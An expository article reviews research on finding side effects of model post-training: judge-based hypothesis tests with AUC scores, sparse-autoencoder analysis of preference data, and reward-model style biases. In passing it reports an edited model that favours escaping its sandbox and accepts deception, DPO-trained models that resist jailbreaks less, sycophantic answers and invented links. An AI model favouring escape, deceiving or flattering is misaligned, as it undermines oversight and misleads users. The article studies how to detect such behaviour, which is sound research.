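The measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random answer from the original model gets a higher score than a random answer from the changed one, with ties counting as half. Suppose the judge scores three answers from the original model at 80, 60 and 55, and three from the changed model at 70, 40 and 30. The original model's answer scores higher in seven of the nine possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.78. A useless description would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect description would give 1.

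The correction matters because the procedure tests many hypotheses at once. If the two models were identical, about seven of 135 hypotheses would still pass a test at the 5% level. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which orders the $p$-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $i$ hypotheses, where $i$ is the largest number for which

$$p_{(i)} \le 0.05\,\frac{i}{M}$$

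and $M$ is the number of hypotheses. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted hypotheses to 5% or less.

### Recovering planted personas

To test whether the procedure detects a known change, Pope and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model instructed to answer as a certain kind of person. They used 36 personas, one at a time, including a narcissist, a Buddhist and someone who wants power. For each persona, they looked only at hypotheses from the other 35 topics, so no group of prompts was about the persona's own trait. They repeated the whole experiment four times.

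On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed. Their mean AUC was 0.94 on new prompts from the same topic (the within-context AUC) and 0.88 on prompts from other topics (the cross-context AUC). Another language model then judged whether each hypothesis described the planted persona. Every run produced at least one hypothesis that did, and on average 65% of the topics produced one. On a sample of 60 hypotheses, the model's verdicts matched one human rater's on 83% and another's on 77%, and the two raters matched each other on 77%.

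Some personas were much harder to recover. Opposition to LGBTQ rights showed up in only 10% of topics, probably because the model was reluctant to adopt that persona. Support for gun rights showed up in 46%, since it tends to appear only when a prompt touches on related questions.

This test is easier than finding an accidental change, because an instruction to play a character affects nearly every answer, while a side effect of training may affect only a few. The AUCs in the paper's real cases are lower, with averages between 0.58 and 0.74 among the hypotheses that passed.

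### An edited model whose scores barely moved

Those three real cases were distillation, in which Llama 3.1 8B learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1; knowledge editing, which changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B by altering its weights directly; and unlearning, in which developers trained Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter. None was preference tuning. The procedure doesn't depend on how the second model was made, so anyone could apply it to OLMo 2 before and after DPO, but these results can't show how many side effects it would find there.

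The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed over three runs.

| | Persona (135 hypotheses) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

Knowledge editing provides the strongest argument for the method. The usual Persona score compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the model's first word. By that measure, the ten edits changed almost nothing, with an average shift of about 0.015 per category. Yet about 41 of the 135 descriptions distinguished the two models' full answers. The edited model often turned a question into a psychological questionnaire with rating scales. On BOLD prompts, it described film actors as political exiles or prisoners with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. One of the ten edits had made the model answer that an unrelated man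 died in Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the new fact had apparently affected its answers on other subjects.

The side effects found in the unlearned model depended heavily on the prompts. No hypothesis passed on Persona, which suggests that the method raises few false alarms, but ten passed on BOLD. The model left sentences unfinished, gave vague answers and made more factual errors, though none of the hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. An evaluator who used only Persona would have concluded that the unlearning had no side effects.

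### A detectable difference and a harmful one

AUC measures how easily a judge can tell two models apart, which has little to do with how much the difference matters. These are four of the differences that Pope and colleagues describe in detail:

| Change and topic | The changed model's answers | AUC, same topic | AUC, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, narcissism | Analyse the statement step by step | 0.900 | 0.865 |
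| Editing, neuroticism | Sound clinical and cite named tests | 0.729 | 0.607 |
| Editing, escaping a sandbox | Describe it as imprisonment and more often favour escape | 0.584 | 0.492 |
| Editing, dishonesty for good ends | More readily accept deception | 0.583 | 0.523 |

The easiest difference to detect is a harmless habit of a model trained on reasoning. The two differences that would worry a safety team are barely detectable, and a developer who read the list from the top would reach them last. The sandbox description (a sandbox is an isolated environment that keeps a program from affecting anything outside it) did no better than guessing on other topics.

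As the paper acknowledges, a hypothesis can also pass the test when only part of it is true. According to the sandbox description, the original model discusses sandboxes in technical terms, as a safety tool. A judge could have told the two models' answers apart by that vocabulary alone, even if the edited model argued for escape no more often than the original. If part of a description is worrying, the sensible next step is an ordinary test of that behaviour alone, with enough prompts to estimate how often it occurs.

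The count of 41 is uncertain, because its standard deviation over the three runs was 12 and it depends on the judge. For the edited model, an average of 29.3 hypotheses per prompt collection passed under the main judge, a Qwen model, compared with 14.0 under Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 16.7 under GPT-5 nano. Distillation ranked as the largest change and unlearning as the smallest under all three judges, so this broad ranking is more reliable than the count. A weaker judge misses real differences, so a short list may be due to a poor judge as well as a small change.

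Rare behaviour is the most serious gap for preference tuning. Suppose two models differ only in that one gives a harmful answer 7.63% of the time, the rate Xiao and Aranguri measured in OLMo 2 for harmful requests with a formatting instruction. If the judge recognised every harmful answer and scored the rest at random, the AUC would be

$$0.0763 \times 1 + 0.9237 \times 0.5 = 0.538.$$

In the knowledge-editing runs on Persona, with 200 scored answers per hypothesis, the lowest AUC that passed was about 0.586. Detecting an AUC of 0.538 four times out of five would take about 1,400 scored answers for a single hypothesis, and more after the correction. GPT-5 would also have to identify the behaviour first, and a sample of 20 answers has a 20% chance of containing no harmful ones. All this assumes prompts that combine a harmful request with a formatting instruction, and an evaluator who didn't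 already suspect the problem would have little reason to collect such prompts.

The procedure costs about $0.09 per hypothesis, or roughly $20 in model fees for all 200 hypotheses, not counting the computing time for the answers. That is cheap enough to run it after every training stage with several collections of prompts.

### Reading the pairs before training

A behaviour that is rare in sampled answers may be easier to find in the training data, where a group of a few hundred similar pairs can stand out. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) searched Dolci, the preference data for AllenAI's OLMo 3 models, for concepts that distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. It also trained models on the data to check whether the predicted changes occurred. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva and colleagues, 2025) had already used similar tools to describe preference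 data.

Their main tool is a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that re-expresses a language model's internal state as a combination of features from a very long list, with only a few of them active at a time. Many features respond mainly to one recognisable thing, such as scripture or the stock phrases of a refusal. The team grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters, each standing roughly for a concept. For each preference pair and each cluster they computed

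$$u = \frac{n_w - n_l}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of features in the cluster, $n_w$ the number active only in the chosen answer, and $n_l$ the number active only in the rejected one. (A feature counts as active if it responds to more than 1% of an answer's tokens.) If a refusal cluster has ten features, of which one is active only in the chosen answer and six only in the rejected answer, $u$ is −0.5.

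The team then sorted about 247,000 pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer was chosen. They didn't group by $u$ itself because the groups would then differ in $u$ by construction. For each group and cluster, they compared the average $u$ inside the group with the average outside it. The outside average is a baseline, needed because chosen answers may be longer and so activate more features of every kind. As an invented example, if refusal features average −0.30 in a group about weapons and +0.02 elsewhere, the labels in that group favour answers that don't refuse.

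With 814 clusters and 512 groups there are about 417,000 combinations, so many will show a striking difference by chance. The team keeps a combination only if the difference has the same sign in both halves of the data, but a chance result would pass that check half the time. They also rank the combinations by the smaller of the two halves' effects, which guards better against chance results.

As a better check, the team ran DPO on a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been through SFT on Dolci, sampled answers before and after, and measured how much each concept had shifted. The predictions from the preference pairs explained 90% of the variation in the observed shifts ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version of the analysis starts from a type of prompt and looks for how its chosen answers differ. Its predictions were less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$), perhaps because many prompt types made up only about 0.1%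 of the data.

These are impressive figures for a prediction made before training. But the prompts for the sampled answers also came from Dolci, so the result shows that the labels predict how a model's answers will change on similar prompts, and is weaker evidence about different ones. The team also used sparse-autoencoder features both to predict the shifts and to measure them, so a behaviour that the autoencoder has no feature for would be missing from both the predictions and the measurements.

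### What the Dolci pairs taught

The search turned up groups of pairs in which the chosen answer complies with an unsafe request. After DPO, the model did worse on tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It refused fewer harmful requests than the SFT model. It also refused fewer harmless ones, which was an improvement, so DPO had made the model more willing to answer in general.

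The loss of refusals appeared in all four models that Bhalla and colleagues tested, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters. According to an appendix, the largest was trained on the Tülu 3 preference data instead of Dolci. Xiao and Aranguri also traced harmful compliance to pairs in OLMo 2's data. Together, these findings suggest that the fault is common in AllenAI's preference collections.

When the team started from types of prompt, it found narrower habits that few people would have thought to test for. Some pairs favoured flattering replies to speculative physics questions, and others favoured fan fiction with questionable content. Others rewarded knowledge of benchmark datasets, which could make later test results less trustworthy. On sensitive topics, chosen answers contained more web links, and nearly all the model-produced links that the team inspected were invented. All four behaviours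 became more common after DPO.

The physics example also shows that a pattern in the data may not be the source of a behaviour. On general tests of sycophancy, the SFT model already scored high, and DPO changed the score only slightly. The team found little sycophancy in the preference pairs outside the physics group. Removing that group would have fixed only a small part of the problem, because most of it predated preference tuning.

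### Suppressing one trait moves others

Bhalla and colleagues also planted traits, but for a different purpose from Pope and colleagues. They rewrote about 5% of the SFT answers, and replaced about 5% of the DPO pairs, to favour one of five traits, such as formality, overconfidence or a fondness for the word "goblin". The poisoned models picked up the traits, and goblins appeared in about half of the sampled answers to a collection of ability tests. The team then repeated DPO with one of four countermeasures:

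- Token filtering leaves out of training the words that express the trait.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the trait, then drops the instruction afterwards.
- Activation steering pushes the model's internal state towards the trait during training.
- Reward shaping corrects the reward for how strongly each answer shows the trait.

The last three work by giving the labels another explanation, so that the model has less reason to acquire the trait itself. In DPO, this amounts to adding a term to the reward margin $m$:

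$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m + \lambda\,\Delta s).$$

Here $\Delta s$ is how much more strongly the chosen answer expresses the trait than the rejected one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. At the start of training, the margin $m$ is zero. If $\lambda\,\Delta s$ is 2, the slope of the loss with respect to $m$ is then 0.12 instead of 0.50, so the pair's gradient is about a quarter as large.

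All four methods reduced the planted traits. Token filtering worked less well on traits that affect a whole answer, such as formality. However, the team knew which trait it had planted and built its detector from examples of that trait. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can suppress a known trait, but gives little evidence about whether the search would have found it.

Suppression also had side effects. In another experiment, the team tried to reduce just one of five formatting habits that DPO had encouraged: bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes. They counted each habit by searching the answers for the relevant characters, without using a judge. With most methods, the other four habits declined too. Detectors built for bold text, for instance, seem to have responded to decorated text in general. Detectors based on sparse-autoencoder features were more selective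 but reduced formatting less.

The spillover did little damage here, since people who want fewer emojis may also want less bold text. It would matter more with refusals, where the aim is for the model to refuse more harmful requests but not more harmless ones. Reward shaping came closest, and fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without a matching rise for harmless ones. For the four narrow habits, even the best countermeasure produced a statistically reliable reduction only in invented links.

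### A taste for style in reward models and judges

One possible source of the heavy formatting in chosen answers is the language models that label preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four public reward models, and three commercial language models acting as judges, for five biases: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

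For each bias, the team took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, for example by padding it with redundant phrases. GPT-4o then rewrote that version without the exaggeration. The team compared the two rewrites with each other so that effects of rewriting wouldn't be mistaken for effects of the feature. Three people also judged each pair, and the team used the majority judgment.

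The team reports skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the exaggerated version, and what they call miscalibration, the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority. Skew was above 60% overall, and miscalibration averaged 39.4%.

A high skew may reflect what people prefer. The reward models preferred lists 89.5% of the time, the most extreme figure the paper highlights, but their miscalibration on lists was only about 15%, because people usually preferred them too. Miscalibration was over 50% for jargon and vagueness, so a coin toss would have agreed with people more often on those pairs. The commercial judges preferred sycophantic answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred them about half the time. This bias is a problem for any developer who uses such a judge to measure whether tuning has made a model more sycophantic.

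Even a perfect reward model would sometimes disagree with the human majority, because a majority of three people can be wrong. If raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, as the InstructGPT contractors did, and made their errors independently, the majority would pick the worse answer on about 7% of pairs. That is far below 39.4%, so noise in the human votes explains only a small part of the disagreement.

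The reward models had all learned from the same collection of preference data, so the team looked there for the cause. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used list formatting, that answer was the preferred one 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. The reward models favoured lists more often, in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs. Those pairs differ in little except the feature, so even a small bonus for lists can decide nearly every comparison. Skew therefore measures how consistently a model favours a feature, but not how large a drop in other qualities the feature can offset.

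Across the five biases, the amount of the feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of human ones. The opposite signs matter more than the ratio because they mean that people slightly disliked the exaggerated features, while the reward model favored them. Tuning against such a model would tend to add features that its users slightly dislike.

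Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was the rejected one. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, but miscalibration fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap can shrink more than miscalibration because a model may prefer the exaggerated version as often as people do, but on different pairs. Performance on the general benchmark RewardBench stayed about the same, so a developer relying on that score would not have noticed the biases or their partial removal.
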